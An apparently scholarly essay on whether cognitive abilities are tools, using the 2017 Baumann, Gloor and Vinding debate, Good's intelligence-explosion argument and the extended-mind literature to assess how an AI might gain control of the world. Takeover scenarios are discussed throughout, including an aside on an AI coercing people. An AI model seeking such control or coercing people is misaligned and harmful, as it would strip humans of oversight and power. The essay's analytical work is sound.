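# Are cognitive abilities tools? Mutual dependence between minds and technology, and what it means for AI takeover

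## What the dispute is about

In 2017, three people who write about the long-term future disagreed publicly about the sentence "Intelligence is the only advantage we have over lions." They were really arguing about AI takeover, the scenario in which AI systems gain control of the world and people lose it. A common argument for taking this scenario seriously is that people run the planet and lions don't because people are smarter, so something much smarter than people would probably end up running people. The argument depends on its explanation of how humans gained control, which is what the three disagreed about.

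### The 2017 exchange

The three were Tobias Baumann, Lukas Gloor and Magnus Vinding. Baumann later co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, which studies how to reduce severe suffering. Vinding, who has a mathematics degree from Copenhagen according to the center's *Team* page, had written the book *Reflections on Intelligence* the year before. Baumann's conversation with Gloor, a researcher with similar concerns, started the dispute and appeared on the blog of the Center on Long-Term Risk.

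In that conversation in *Tool use and intelligence*, Baumann called the lion sentence a bit confused. He argued that people beat lions with weapons, which came out of thousands of years of cultural evolution, and that a lone human without technology has about as little control over the Earth as a lion does. Gloor answered that hominids had driven large animals extinct across several continents, and that a lion couldn't have used the weapons anyway. He argued that tools amplify intelligence. A superintelligence (a mind far beyond any human's) in the Stone Age might run out of electricity before it achieved anything. Today it would have many more tools within reach, and in a hundred years more still, unless people protected those tools from it. Gloor therefore expected a quick AI takeover to become more likely as society's technology advances.

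Baumann gave the credit to the billions of agents, past and present, who had built tools for humans and passed on what they knew. The lion, he argued, "just got unlucky because no one worked to make him more powerful". Gloor asked what a tool tailored to *inferior* cognitive ability would even look like, and Baumann granted that this was a fair point. He also gave a decent probability to a smarter-than-human general AI achieving dominance, perhaps by coercing people into doing whatever it couldn't do itself. But he doubted that intelligence has a single measure. He expected machines to overtake people in one domain after another, with people staying ahead in some areas, such as social skills, for a long time.

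Gloor had also described Vinding as someone who thinks that innate differences in intelligence don't matter much. Vinding denied this in *Response to a Conversation on “Intelligence”* in July 2017. He wrote that differences in IQ clearly matter in many contexts, and he agreed with Gloor that the mathematician John von Neumann did things an average brain could not have. But he objected to the lion sentence as an explanation of human success, arguing that a competent head on a body without arms or legs will not get away from a lion. He attributed that success to a particular set of tools: upright walking, vocal cords, dexterous hands and a brain that can acquire culture.

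Baumann and Gloor both wondered whether they were mostly arguing about words. To some extent they were, but Vinding and Gloor also disagree about whether advancing technology makes a quick AI takeover more likely, and no definition of intelligence will settle that. Vinding gave three reasons to doubt that it does: an AI system's rivals would also be more capable, the system would have more technology to master before it could take over, and society would know more about the limits and risks of AI.

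### Two senses of "intelligence"

In 2022 Vinding distinguished two meanings of "intelligence". The first is an individual's cognitive abilities, such as reasoning, memory, perception and planning, which are the sort of abilities IQ tests sample. The second is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, by whatever means. "Cognitive ability" and "goal-achieving ability" are less confusing names. Baumann called the second one "power", but Gloor was using "intelligence" in this second sense when he wrote that cultural evolution had greatly increased it, through developments such as agriculture and the printing press.

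The second sense comes from the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007), who wanted a definition in *Universal Intelligence* that would fit people, animals and machines. They looked for what ten definitions from psychology had in common and found an individual dealing with an environment, a goal at which the individual can succeed or fail, and situations it could not have fully anticipated. Their summary was "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

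They then turned this into a formula. Let π be the agent, μ an environment, V(π, μ) the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, and K(μ) the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments with bounded total reward. In words: add up how well the agent does everywhere, and count simple environments for more than complicated ones. The weighting is a choice, which Legg and Hutter justify by Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification, and with other weights two agents could change places in the ranking.

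Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the *effect* of mental capacities, and they explicitly do not list the capacities themselves. A group of 52 experts had listed some, describing intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning and learning from experience. Legg and Hutter allow that other capacities, including some that humans lack, could have the same effect.

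Legg and Hutter's definition seems to allow for Vinding's arms, legs and factories, but they apply it to an agent and treat everything outside the agent, including culture, as part of its environment. If an astronomer gets a telescope, the astronomer's universal intelligence stays the same and the environment gets easier. Vinding applies the same wording to people together with their tools, and often to a whole civilisation. So two people can both cite the definition and still disagree about whether a telescope makes anyone more intelligent.

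A Moon landing shows how much cognitive ability can differ from goal-achieving ability. It took engineers with great cognitive ability, but also alloys, rocket fuel, radio, computers, a launch site and a state that could pay for it all. Without those things, the same engineers would be just as cognitively able but could not reach the Moon. Everyone in the dispute accepts that cognitive ability is part of goal-achieving ability. They disagree about how large a part it is, and about whether an agent with enough of it would get the rest as a matter of course.

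Cognitive ability also comes partly from other people. Vinding distinguishes cognitive *talent*, such as the capacity to learn mathematics, from the cognitive *ability* of someone who has learned mathematics because their culture taught it. Gloor made nearly the same distinction in 2017, between innate cognitive algorithms and the difference they make after a lifetime of learning. Psychologists make a related distinction between fluid intelligence (a flexible, innate ability to deal with new problems) and crystallised intelligence (acquired knowledge and skill). Legg and Hutter say it is difficult to determine how much the two influence each other.

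This matters when people compare species, because a schooled human adult has the advantage over a chimpanzee in both talent and schooling. Gloor conceded in Baumann's *Tool use and intelligence* that humans are "cheating" to some extent, since nobody provides free education for chimpanzee children. He added that chimpanzees wouldn't get very far even with schooling, which is a claim about talent.

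### Good's argument, and where it changes the subject

The classic argument that AI could race ahead of people comes from the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued in three steps:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it far surpasses every person, however clever, at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
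3. Those machines could design better ones again. An "intelligence explosion" follows, human intelligence falls far behind, and people never need to invent anything else.

Good attached a condition to the last point: the machine has to be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

Step 1 is entirely about cognitive ability. The subject starts to change in step 2, with the word "design". A design is a product of thought, but turning it into a better machine can take factories, energy and many failed experiments. The gap between design and machine is small if the better machine is just a better program for existing computers, but it may be large if the machine needs new chips. By the end of step 3, Good is talking about goal-achieving ability, because people can stop inventing only if the machine can deliver whatever they wanted inventions for. The shift is clearer in an earlier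 version of the argument, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), in which people hand over "all the problems of science and technology" as soon as machines can design better machines.

The philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that these joints are visible. One premise, as Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, puts it, is a "proportionality thesis": increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He points out that this could fail. Perhaps a 10% gain in one generation yields 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. (In that case the gains compound to only about 21% in total, however many generations there are.)

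Chalmers also shows how to make the argument without assuming that intelligence is a single thing. Suppose G is a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and H is a capacity that people care about for its own sake. Chalmers's examples of H include the capacity to take over the world. Most such capacities do not amplify themselves, so an explosion in G produces an explosion in H only if the two are suitably correlated. Chalmers is fairly optimistic that they can be, since the correlation only has to hold within some type of system that people can build. But he regards whether it holds as a substantive question for each capacity, and Gloor and Vinding disagree about the answer for the capacity to take over the world.

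Critics also dispute other parts of Good's argument. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, says that Good's claim is most naturally read as assuming an unambiguous concept of general intelligence. Thorstad grants that concept for the sake of argument and disputes the assumptions about growth. Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, disputes step 2. He argues that human ingenuity has never designed machines on its own, since engineers already depend on programs that make calculations no human could make. On his account, superhuman intellectual abilities have been helping to build their own successors for some time.

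### Vinding's position as three claims

Near the end of his 2017 reply Vinding writes that he fails to see in what sense cognitive abilities are not tools. He adds that the causal arrows between tools are "far more mutual" than in the story where intelligence, meaning some subset of cognitive tools, comes to control all the others. That is at least three claims:

1. Cognitive abilities, including those of software, are tools.
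2. Causes between tools run in both directions.
3. No subset of cognitive tools will come to control all the rest.

In the first claim, "tool" means anything that serves as a means to an end, whether inside or outside its user. In *Disjunctive AI scenarios*, a summary and critique of Vinding's book from January 2017, Sotala sorts these tools into cognitive, anatomical, physical, cultural and societal ones. Societal tools include the manufacturers, shops and delivery companies that let someone obtain a laptop that no single person could build. Vinding counts even RNA as a tool, one that built another tool, DNA, which in turn built brains. Gloor would rather distinguish cognitive ability from tools, as the thing that puts them to use.

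The second claim is about how history has gone. Better materials let people harvest more energy, which leads to better knowledge and better materials. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, since everything could be a tool even if one tool made all the others. It is also comparative, so influence could be "far more mutual" than in the story he rejects even if some tools had much more of it than others.

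The third claim is the one that matters for takeover, and Vinding never states it flatly; it is the natural strong reading of his rejection of the control story. It does not follow from the first two. A hand and a hammer are both tools, and the hand still swings the hammer. A king depends on farmers for food while they depend on him for defence, and he rules them all the same. (The first claim also does less work than its prominence suggests: someone who refuses to call reasoning a tool can accept the other two without contradiction.)

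Vinding needs further premises to reach the third claim. He might say that the tools an AI system depends on are hard to replace, that whoever holds them can refuse to cooperate, and that both will remain true as AI improves. In a passage Sotala quotes, Vinding's book argues along these lines that much of the know-how that runs the economy is not written down, so a system would have to work with the people who have it to expand the economy. Sotala found this less compelling than he would have a few years earlier. He argued that tacit knowledge is largely pattern recognition, which was fast becoming one of AI's strengths.

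The third claim bears on whether an AI system that gains a lead in cognitive ability can count on getting everything else, or would still have to get factories, energy and cooperation from those who already have them. It also bears on whether mutual dependence among many actors keeps power spread out, or lasts only until one actor, or a community of AIs trading among themselves, no longer needs the others.

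## What counts as a tool, and whether a cognitive ability does

Whether cognitive abilities are tools, as Vinding claims, depends mostly on what "tool" means. Biologists who study animals use the strictest definition, which excludes all cognitive abilities. Vinding's definition includes all of them, as well as RNA. Several psychologists and philosophers take positions in between, where reading may be a tool but eyesight isn't. Their reasons concern how people come to have an ability, which also affects who else can get it.

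### Tools in the study of animals

Biologists wanted a definition of tool use so that they could compare species. Benjamin Beck's 1980 definition was the standard for decades, and the main point of reference now is a 2011 update by Shumaker and colleagues. Under the update, an animal uses a tool when it holds and directly manipulates an object outside its body, and orients it properly, to change the form, position or condition of something more efficiently, including the animal itself. The tool can be alive, as when a macaque grabs an infant to use as a shield against an attacker.

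Hands, claws and beaks don't count as tools. *Tool Use Beyond Humans* (Dani and Ramsey, 2025) explains that the classic definitions all describe a three-way relation between a user, a tool, and a target that the user affects with the tool. A hand counts as part of the user, because the user holds the tool with it. A capuchin monkey hanging from a pole by its tail isn't using a tool, because only two things are involved, the monkey and the pole.

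The category still has odd borders. According to Oxford University Press's blog, an otter that pounds molluscs on a rock balanced on its chest is using a tool, but a chimpanzee that pounds a nut on rocky ground is not. Beck also required the object to be unattached. In *Revisiting the Definition of Animal Tool Use*, St. Amant and Horton (2007) imagined a bird that swings a hook on a string until it catches the handle of a bucket of food. Beck's wording excludes this because the other end of the string is anchored. They argued that how much control the animal has over the object matters more, and that "unattached" is a stand-in for it. They also wanted to include tools that carry information, such as the stick a gorilla uses to test the depth of water.

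If control is what matters, a person's memory or attention might seem to qualify, since people control both to some extent. What keeps them out is the requirement that a tool be external. Crain, Giray and Abramson (2013), in *A Tool for Every Job*, compared ten published definitions and found 19 different criteria, none of which appeared in all ten. The commonest was the use of an external object, which appeared in seven. (The other three still talk about objects, so they don't let memory in either.)

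This is a sensible rule for researchers who want to record what animals do without guessing at what they think. But it excludes memory and reasoning by definition, not because anyone found by studying animals that a memory differs from a stick in a way that matters for reaching goals.

### Tools for thinking

In *The Instrumental Method in Psychology* (1930), the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky defined "psychological tools" as artificial devices that people use to master mental processes, their own or someone else's. His examples include language, counting systems, algebra, writing, maps and memory tricks. A knot tied in a handkerchief as a reminder changes only the person who tied it, unlike a hammer, which changes the nail. Normally, one thing has to call another to mind directly. The knot replaces that link with two ordinary associations, one from the first thing to the knot and one from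 the knot to the second thing. The person has rearranged natural processes to get a result that those processes wouldn't reliably have produced on their own.

People can also internalise psychological tools. In *Internalization of Higher Psychological Functions*, published in English in 1978, Vygotsky described children who at first need external signs to memorise something. Later they manage without them and seem simply to have got better at remembering, but Vygotsky thought they were now carrying out the whole operation with signs internally. Similarly, people who have practised long enough on an abacus can learn to calculate by moving imaginary beads, a technique known as mental abacus. Vygotsky added that many functions never move beyond the external stage. Most people, for example, still need paper for long multiplication.

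The philosopher Daniel Dennett's book *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* opens, according to *Book review* (2016), with Bo Dahlbom's remark that "you can't do much thinking with your bare brain", any more than you can do much carpentry with your bare hands. Dennett's tools range from labels and metaphors to "intuition pumps", which are thought experiments that persuade, sometimes wrongly. Digital Podcast's summary of his 2013 London lecture (LSE, *Daniel Dennett/ Christian List*, 2013) describes thinking tools as "cultural software" that people install in their brains, as they download small programs to a phone.

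In Dennett's account, culture supplies programs and the brain runs them. The Oxford psychologist Cecilia Heyes gives culture a larger role. In *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, Heyes (2019) distinguishes the mind's grist (beliefs and techniques) from its mills (the mechanisms that process them). She argues that culture makes some of the mills too, and she calls these "cognitive gadgets". Her clearest example is literacy. Skilled readers have brain mechanisms dedicated to reading, but writing is only 5,000 to 6,000 years old, too recent for genes to have evolved for it, so the design of these mechanisms must come from culture. Heyes extends this argument to imitation, language and mindreading (working out what others think and feel), but her case there is weaker. Critics who replied to her article thought she dismissed inherited instincts too quickly.

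Heyes thinks culture builds only part of the mind, starting from a genetic "starter kit" that includes friendliness towards other people, attention to faces and voices, and better general learning and executive control than other apes have. In her account, the gadgets develop from this kit through a great deal of social contact. *The cultural evolution of teaching* applies the same account to teaching, which children would assemble from "old parts" such as the ability to notice the difference between a beginner's performance and an expert's. If that is right, teaching is a gadget that helps to produce other gadgets, which is the sort of thing Vinding means by tools building tools.

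In *Building Inner Tools*, Goldstone applies the idea to parts of a single brain. The argument for an extended mind holds that a notebook can count as part of someone's mind if it does the job of a memory. Goldstone reverses this argument, saying that if people would accept something made of metal as a component of a distributed system, they should also accept it when it is made of neurons. When a person learns to read, a small region on the left side of the brain becomes specialised for recognising written words, and Goldstone calls this region "a tool par excellence" for deciphering them.

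Goldstone argues that people adjust their own brain regions all the time, though only indirectly. This is a reply to the objection that a brain region can't be much of a tool if its owner can't adjust it. Susan Barry couldn't use both eyes together to see depth, and gave herself the ability by placing coloured beads at different distances and forcing her eyes to fixate on them. Depth vision is one of the strongest candidates for a self-contained module that thought cannot reach, so her case is hard to reconcile with the view that inner equipment is fixed. The simplest way to adjust a module is to let it produce varied responses and reward the good ones. Trainers used this method to teach pigeons to sort images of benign and malignant breast tumours, and individual birds reached 85% accuracy.

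### The same eight cases

The table applies four of these accounts to eight cases. The accounts discuss only a few of these cases, so most entries are inferred from their criteria. Vinding's broad sense of "tool" has no column because every case counts as a tool under it.

| Case | Animal tool use | Vygotsky's psychological tools | Heyes's gadgets | Goldstone's inner and outer tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
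| Hammer | Yes | No, it acts on nails | No | Yes, outer |
| Abacus | Yes, if handling information counts | Yes | No | Yes, outer |
| Mental abacus | No | Yes, moved inside | Probably | Yes, inner |
| Long multiplication | No, only the pencil | Yes | Unclear | Yes, once practised |
| Reading | No | Writing is the tool | Yes | Yes, inner |
| The eye | No | No | No | As far as training shapes its use |
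| Working memory | No | No | No | As far as training shapes it |
| Chess program | Doubtful | If it guides the user's thinking | No | Yes, outer |

Dennett's thinking tools would include the mental abacus and long multiplication, but not the eye or working memory, which are the hardware those tools run on.

The chess program is listed as doubtful under the biologists' definition because Shumaker and colleagues class hunting with a rifle as construction, like nest building, rather than tool use, since the shooter doesn't directly manipulate the bullet. Dani and Ramsey find this hard to justify, and a chess player has even less contact with the program's calculations than a shooter has with a bullet. Long multiplication is unclear for Heyes because it could be grist, a technique that general mechanisms carry out, or it could become a mechanism of its own with enough practice. Working memory,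 the capacity to hold a few things in mind while using them, is close to the executive control in her starter kit.

The most instructive comparison is between a real abacus and an imagined one. People who calculate with imagined beads use the same method as people with real ones, get the same answer, and learned the method from others in the same way. A definition that counts only the real abacus as a tool distinguishes the two only by location. Location may be a good criterion for a biologist recording observations, but it is a poor one for explaining what a person can achieve.

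Vinding doesn't need the broad sense of "tool" for abilities that people learn from their culture, since narrower ideas from Vygotsky and Heyes cover many of them. He needs it for the eye, working memory and whatever else people are born with, which are the abilities someone like Gloor is likely to mention when he says that cognitive ability puts tools to use.

### The argument in five steps

Vinding doesn't argue for the claim at length, and leaves it to his opponents to say how cognitive abilities differ from tools. His reasoning seems to be this:

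1. A tool is anything that serves as a means to an end.
2. Cognitive abilities, including those of software, serve as means to ends.
3. So cognitive abilities are tools.
4. Apart from all these abilities, there is no further thing that is intelligence itself.
5. So the contrast between intelligence and tools is really a contrast between some tools and others.

Hardly anyone would deny step 2, and step 3 follows from the first two, so whether to accept step 3 depends almost entirely on the definition in step 1. Step 4, by contrast, is an empirical claim about how minds are built, and it could turn out to be false. If one faculty powered all of a person's other abilities, it would still be a tool in the broad sense, but the contrast in step 5 would be worth keeping. Psychologists' evidence about a general factor in test scores is relevant to whether such a faculty exists.

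An obvious objection to step 1 is that it makes nearly everything a tool and is therefore uninformative. Dani and Ramsey report that some researchers in animal behaviour have a similar problem with a much narrower definition. These researchers think "tool use" covers such varied behaviour that knowing an animal uses tools reveals little about the rest of its life. In one experiment, Teschke and colleagues gave four problems to woodpecker finches that use tools, woodpecker finches that don't, and a related species that doesn't. They expected the tool users to learn faster, but the tool users did no better on the physical problems and excelled at only one general learning task. If the narrower category predicts so little, adding body parts and mental abilities will hardly make it predict more.

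Vygotsky made a similar complaint about the American pragmatist John Dewey, who had called speech the tool of tools. Vygotsky argued that equating signs with tools erases the difference between mastering nature and mastering oneself. He also criticized psychologists who used "tool" as a loose metaphor, because they never explained how something can be a "means" of thought.

Goldstone offers a way to test such complaints. He judges a category by its inductive power, meaning how much can be predicted about a thing from knowing that it belongs to the category. "Llama" has high inductive power because it predicts size, number of legs and a tendency to spit. "Things to remove from a burning house" has little, though the category is useful during a fire. The broad sense of "tool" also has little, since knowing that reasoning and RNA are both tools doesn't help anyone predict what either will do.

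But Vinding uses the word "tool" to counter a circular argument. Suppose someone argues that intelligence will come to control tools because intelligence is, by definition, what uses them. This definition assumes the conclusion. If we call both of them tools, anyone who still thinks that planning will come to control factories has to identify something about planning and factories that would bring this about. I think this is a good reply to the charge of emptiness, though it may give Vinding less than he wants, because an opponent can still justify the distinction by finding a relevant difference between the two.

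### Tools without a user

In the biologists' definitions a tool always has a user, which makes it hard to claim that all of a person's cognitive abilities are tools. For a single ability, the user can be the person, who can use their memory to find the way home just as they could use a map. But searching a memory takes attention, and directing attention takes some grasp of what matters. If those are tools as well, it seems that someone inside the head must be using them. This inner user would need abilities of its own, which would also be tools and need another user further in. Because this series never ends, it can't explain how anyone uses a tool.

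Vygotsky's account avoids this problem, though it may seem to invite it. He took over Pavlov's comparison of the brain to a telephone exchange, and added that when someone ties a knot as a reminder, an explanation has to include the operator who plugged in the line as well as the equipment. But he also held that such acts break down entirely into natural processes, as the workings of a machine do. His operator is the whole person under another description, not an extra part of the brain that plugs in the line.

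Vinding denies that there is an inner user. "I think it's tools all the way down", he writes, and he supposes one could call him an "intelligence eliminativist". An eliminativist about something thinks it doesn't exist. He accepts that IQ tests measure something informative, but compares it to a country's GDP, a single number that depends on countless different activities. He doesn't think there is a "special intelligence thing" behind the many abilities. He calls the opposite view "intelligence reification" and believes it underlies many worries about sudden take-offs in AI.

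Goldstone reaches a similar position from the difficulty of changing one's own mind. Quitting a bad habit or learning linear algebra should be easy if a unified self has direct access to all its mental parts, but people have to work on themselves indirectly, much as governments put a deposit on cans instead of ordering everyone to recycle. He concludes that there may be no central "we" that depends on outlying components, only components that imperfectly control one another and tools that shape other tools "without needing a separate, original user at all".

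This does stop the regress. A thermostat uses a thermometer to run a boiler, and it doesn't need a smaller thermostat inside it to do so. In the same way, one part of a mind can use another without being a little person.

Vinding's illustration, the chain from RNA to brains, is less helpful, because the objection is about what uses the tools, not what made them. (RNA has no ends, so "a means to an end" must here mean something like "a thing with a function".) The chain shows that brains could arise without any prior intelligence, but it leaves open how a finished brain works. A company can grow without anyone planning it and still end up with a boss. Executive control, which Heyes includes in the starter kit, might direct a person's other abilities far more than they direct it. So someone can agree that no special intelligence thing exists and still expect a few cognitive tools to end up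 controlling the rest.

### What still separates an ability from a hammer

Abilities differ from hammers in some ways, whatever one calls them. Goldstone points out that people's modules for perception and action are always at hand, are indispensable, and act as gatekeepers, since a person can use any other tool only through them. This asymmetry favours Gloor. Someone who loses an abacus can still count, and could perhaps make another one, while an abacus is no use to someone who can neither see nor feel the beads. But a gatekeeper isn't necessarily in command, just as a carpenter's hands are needed for the work but don't determine what is built.

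Human abilities also take much longer to copy than a tool like a hammer, which needs only more steel and some work. Heyes disagrees with Dennett's comparison to downloading. She writes that a cognitive mechanism is not a pellet of information that one person can send through the air and plant in another's head. Children learn to read through years of demonstration, instruction and feedback, which gradually shape their cognitive mechanisms to resemble those of the people around them.

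Unlike someone who gives away a hammer, a teacher who passes on reading also keeps the ability. But abilities that depend on teaching can die out. VoxEU's *Cognitive engineers, not choice architects* quotes a passage from Heyes's book in which she imagines a small, isolated group of survivors after a catastrophe. If mental mechanisms were instincts, each new child would have them, but if they are gadgets, the group could lose them along with the knowledge, and even lose the capacity for cultural evolution.

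People can sell a hammer outright, but they can't sell their literacy, only hours of work in which they use it. An employer who wants a skill therefore has to keep dealing with someone who has it, and that person can ask for more money or leave.

For software, these three differences mostly disappear or go the other way. Dennett's comparison is literally true of a chess program, whose ability to play is a file. A buyer can have the whole ability within minutes, and the seller still has it too. A person or a company, rather than the program, owns the ability and can license it, keep it secret or run a thousand copies. Copying a whole program is easy, but transferring one skill from a trained neural network to a different one is harder, and every running copy needs its own chips and electricity. Still, a program's cognitive ability can be owned and sold, and in that respect it is more like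 a hammer than like a person's literacy.

Generality doesn't separate minds from equipment. Working memory helps with almost any task, but so do writing and electricity. The ability to recognise faces is useful for only a few tasks, as is a hammer. AI systems also vary in generality. A chess program is as specialised as a hammer, while a language model can help with work as different as translation and programming.

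The gatekeepers are also different for software. A person's gatekeepers, such as eyes and hands, are part of the body. An AI model can reach files, other programs and machines only through the software around it, which engineers call a harness. The harness may be separate from the model and belong to somebody else, and whoever runs it can rewrite it or switch it off.

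## Whether the line between mind and equipment can be drawn

Engineers can say where an AI model stops and its harness starts, because they made the two separately. It is harder to say where a person's mind stops. Gloor thinks cognitive ability puts tools to use, and Vinding thinks cognitive abilities and tools influence each other, but both seem to need a way to distinguish cognitive abilities from everything else.

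### Otto and Inga

The best-known argument against drawing the line at the skull is in *The Extended Mind*, a 1998 paper by Andy Clark, a philosopher of cognitive science, and David Chalmers, who later rebuilt Good's argument about ultraintelligent machines. The paper starts with the computer game Tetris, in which shapes fall down the screen and the player has to fit them into gaps. A player can check whether a shape fits by rotating it mentally, which takes about a second. Rotating it on the screen with a button takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button. Players often press the button just to find out whether the shape fits.

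If a player had a brain implant that rotated shapes as fast as the button does, most people would call the implant's work part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers ask why the button should be any different if the computation is the same and only its location has changed. Under their general rule, the "parity principle", a part of the world is part of the cognitive process if it does something we would readily call cognitive inside someone's head.

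Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument from thinking to belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the exhibition, looks up the address and goes there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she called it to mind, and Clark and Chalmers think Otto believed it before he opened his notebook. If he had once written "51st Street" by mistake, he would have walked to 51st Street, even if everything inside his skin had been the same.

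The usual objection is that Otto only believes that the address is in the notebook. In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark calls this the "Otto 2-step" and replies that we could also describe Inga as believing that her memory holds the address and then consulting it. We don't, because the extra step explains nothing. She uses her memory automatically, and Otto uses his notebook the same way.

Not every notebook qualifies. Otto's has four features that Clark and Chalmers think matter:

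1. Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He automatically accepts what he finds there.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some point, and it is there because he did.

Clark and Chalmers doubt the fourth criterion, since a person could perhaps acquire a belief without being conscious of it, and Clark's later list omits it. Clark doesn't count a book in his home library as part of his mind. He also excludes Google on a phone, because people don't accept search results as automatically as they accept what they remember. Other people seldom count either, though Clark and Chalmers mention the basketball coach John Wooden, whose wife remembered names for him.

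Clark and Chalmers have some sympathy for the view that the mind includes only what a person can take anywhere. But they think this amounts to a demand for reliability. Otto can lose his notebook, but Inga's memory can also fail if she gets drunk or suffers a brain injury.

### Interacting with a mind and being part of one

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, a reply to Clark, the philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa accuse him of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is to infer that something is part of a person's thinking from its close interaction with the person. They open with a joke about a pencil that thought 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to the mathematician. The nerve cells that make a muscle contract interact closely with the muscle, but they aren't part of it.

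Adams and Aizawa argue that a process is cognitive because of its own nature, and suggest two requirements. One is "non-derived content", which means that at least some of the process's representations don't get their meaning from a convention. The ink in Otto's notebook means 53rd Street only because people have agreed on how to write addresses, while nobody agreed on what the firing of Inga's neurons should mean. The other is that the process must work the way cognitive processes do, and the evidence so far is that brains handle information differently from DVD players, cameras and phones. Adams and Aizawa admit that psychology has no well-established theory of what makes a process cognitive.

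Clark responds to the first requirement with the example of Euler circles, overlapping circles that stand for sets. People can reason by picturing them, and this is surely thought, even though the meaning of the overlap is a convention. Adams and Aizawa answer that the convention explains what circles on paper mean, and that a mental image of them could get its meaning in some other way. On the second requirement, Clark suspects that processes inside the head differ from one another about as much as they differ from processes that use a notebook. In a later reply, *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006), Clark blames much of the quarrel on failures of communication.

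The charge of fallacy seems to miss the main argument, which relies on the notebook doing the job of a memory and not merely on Otto's closeness to it. Zed Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, also deny that it commits the fallacy, though they think the charge raises a real question about when cognition spreads beyond the body. But this defence works only if the notebook does the job of a memory.

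Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, argues that external records don't work the way human memory does. Suppose people memorise a list of married couples, then are told that everyone has divorced and remarried and have to learn the new couples. In experiments of this kind, people learn the second list much more slowly than the first because the old pairs get in the way. Someone with a notepad would write down the second list as easily as the first. People can also keep track of a long discussion in their heads, while anyone who tried to do this on paper would be leafing through pages as the others waited.

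Rupert also finds a dilemma in the four conditions. If the first three are enough, anyone who can call directory assistance already has a belief about every listed person's phone number. Adding the fourth avoids this absurd result, but what counts as part of the mind then depends on an event inside the head, which goes against the spirit of the thesis.

Rupert prefers to say that minds are *embedded* in their surroundings, meaning that thinking happens inside the organism but depends heavily on things outside it, often in unexpected ways. For example, a man who wants to speak to the only other person in a room doesn't need a detailed inner picture of the room, because he can just look for something that moves. Rupert argues that this view explains the same facts as the extended view with less upheaval in psychology, so psychologists should keep it unless the extended view explains more.

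The two sides are in what *Toward a Mechanistic Account of Extended Cognition* calls an "argumentative stalemate", and Kirchhoff identifies a reason for it in *Extended cognition and constitution*. If we describe the job of memory loosely, far too many things count as memory. A more detailed description would rule them out, but the two sides have no agreed way to decide how much detail is right. Rupert's experiments matter a great deal to a psychologist who studies forgetting, but much less to someone who wants to know how Otto got to the museum.

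### Equipment as mind, and mind as equipment

Clark and Chalmers's claim that some equipment is part of cognition is independent of Vinding's claim that cognition is itself equipment. Someone could accept that the notebook is part of Otto's mind and still insist that a mind uses tools but isn't one. Someone else could agree with Vinding that reasoning is a tool and with Adams and Aizawa that it happens only in brains.

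Vinding himself relies on a rough boundary. When he says that a head without limbs won't escape from a lion, he contrasts cognitive abilities with "non-cognitive" tools. The quotation marks are his, but the argument would fail if legs counted as cognition.

In a footnote, Clark and Chalmers discuss a view closer to Vinding's. Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, once suggested treating a person's memory as an external resource, which the "real" inner processes search much as they search the world. Clark and Chalmers like that this treats inner and outer equally, but they suspect that it makes the mind too small for most people's tastes. Vinding goes further than Simon and thinks there are only tools, with no inner user.

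The extended mind thesis could provide a partial defense of the sentence about lions. Baumann credited human success to tools that came out of cultural evolution. If some written records and calculating devices are parts of minds, a defender of the sentence can count them as intelligence. Clark and Chalmers suspect that language, by extending thought into the world, did as much for recent human intellectual development as any change inside the head. But counting these tools as intelligence doesn't change who made them, and no account of the mind treats a spear as cognition.

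Even if Adams and Aizawa are right that there is a sharp boundary around the brain, Vinding's claim that causes run in both directions survives, because two separate things can still affect each other. The boundary even makes the claim easier to state, since we can't say that two things improve each other unless we can tell them apart. Rupert accepts that thinking depends heavily on outside aids, that people who write things down come to use their own memory differently, and that it may weaken from lack of exercise. *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) claims that people build "hybrid thinking systems" by nature, and applies this to work with AI. Rupert could accept the same facts and deny only that the whole hybrid is a mind. His embedded view is therefore enough for Vinding's purposes, without the more controversial claim about Otto.

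For questions about power, how easily someone else can take a thing away matters more than whether it is part of a mind. Clark and Chalmers consider that someone could steal Otto's notebook, and reply that a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain. That may be a fair reply about belief, but stealing a notebook is much easier than brain surgery, which matters to anyone who wants power over Otto.

### Where an AI model stops

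A language model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, are a file that does nothing until another program runs it. So although the weights are the obvious place to draw the line between the model's mind and its equipment, they are a poor match for what Clark and Chalmers call the "Naked Mind", the abilities a person can bring to any task, whatever the surroundings offer.

A running model also has a context, the text it can take in at one time, such as its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of its actions. In most current systems the weights don't change during a task, so what the model retains about the task is in its context or in files that the harness can load back into the context. In a person, we would call this memory rather than equipment.

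Notes that a model wrote earlier and reads before every step are a lot like Otto's notebook, while a web page it has just found is more like Google on a phone. The condition about automatic acceptance has the odd result that the less a model checks the text it retrieves, the better that text qualifies as part of its mind. A calculator or other program that the model calls is like the Tetris button, so the parity principle would count it as part of the model's mind while the model is using it.

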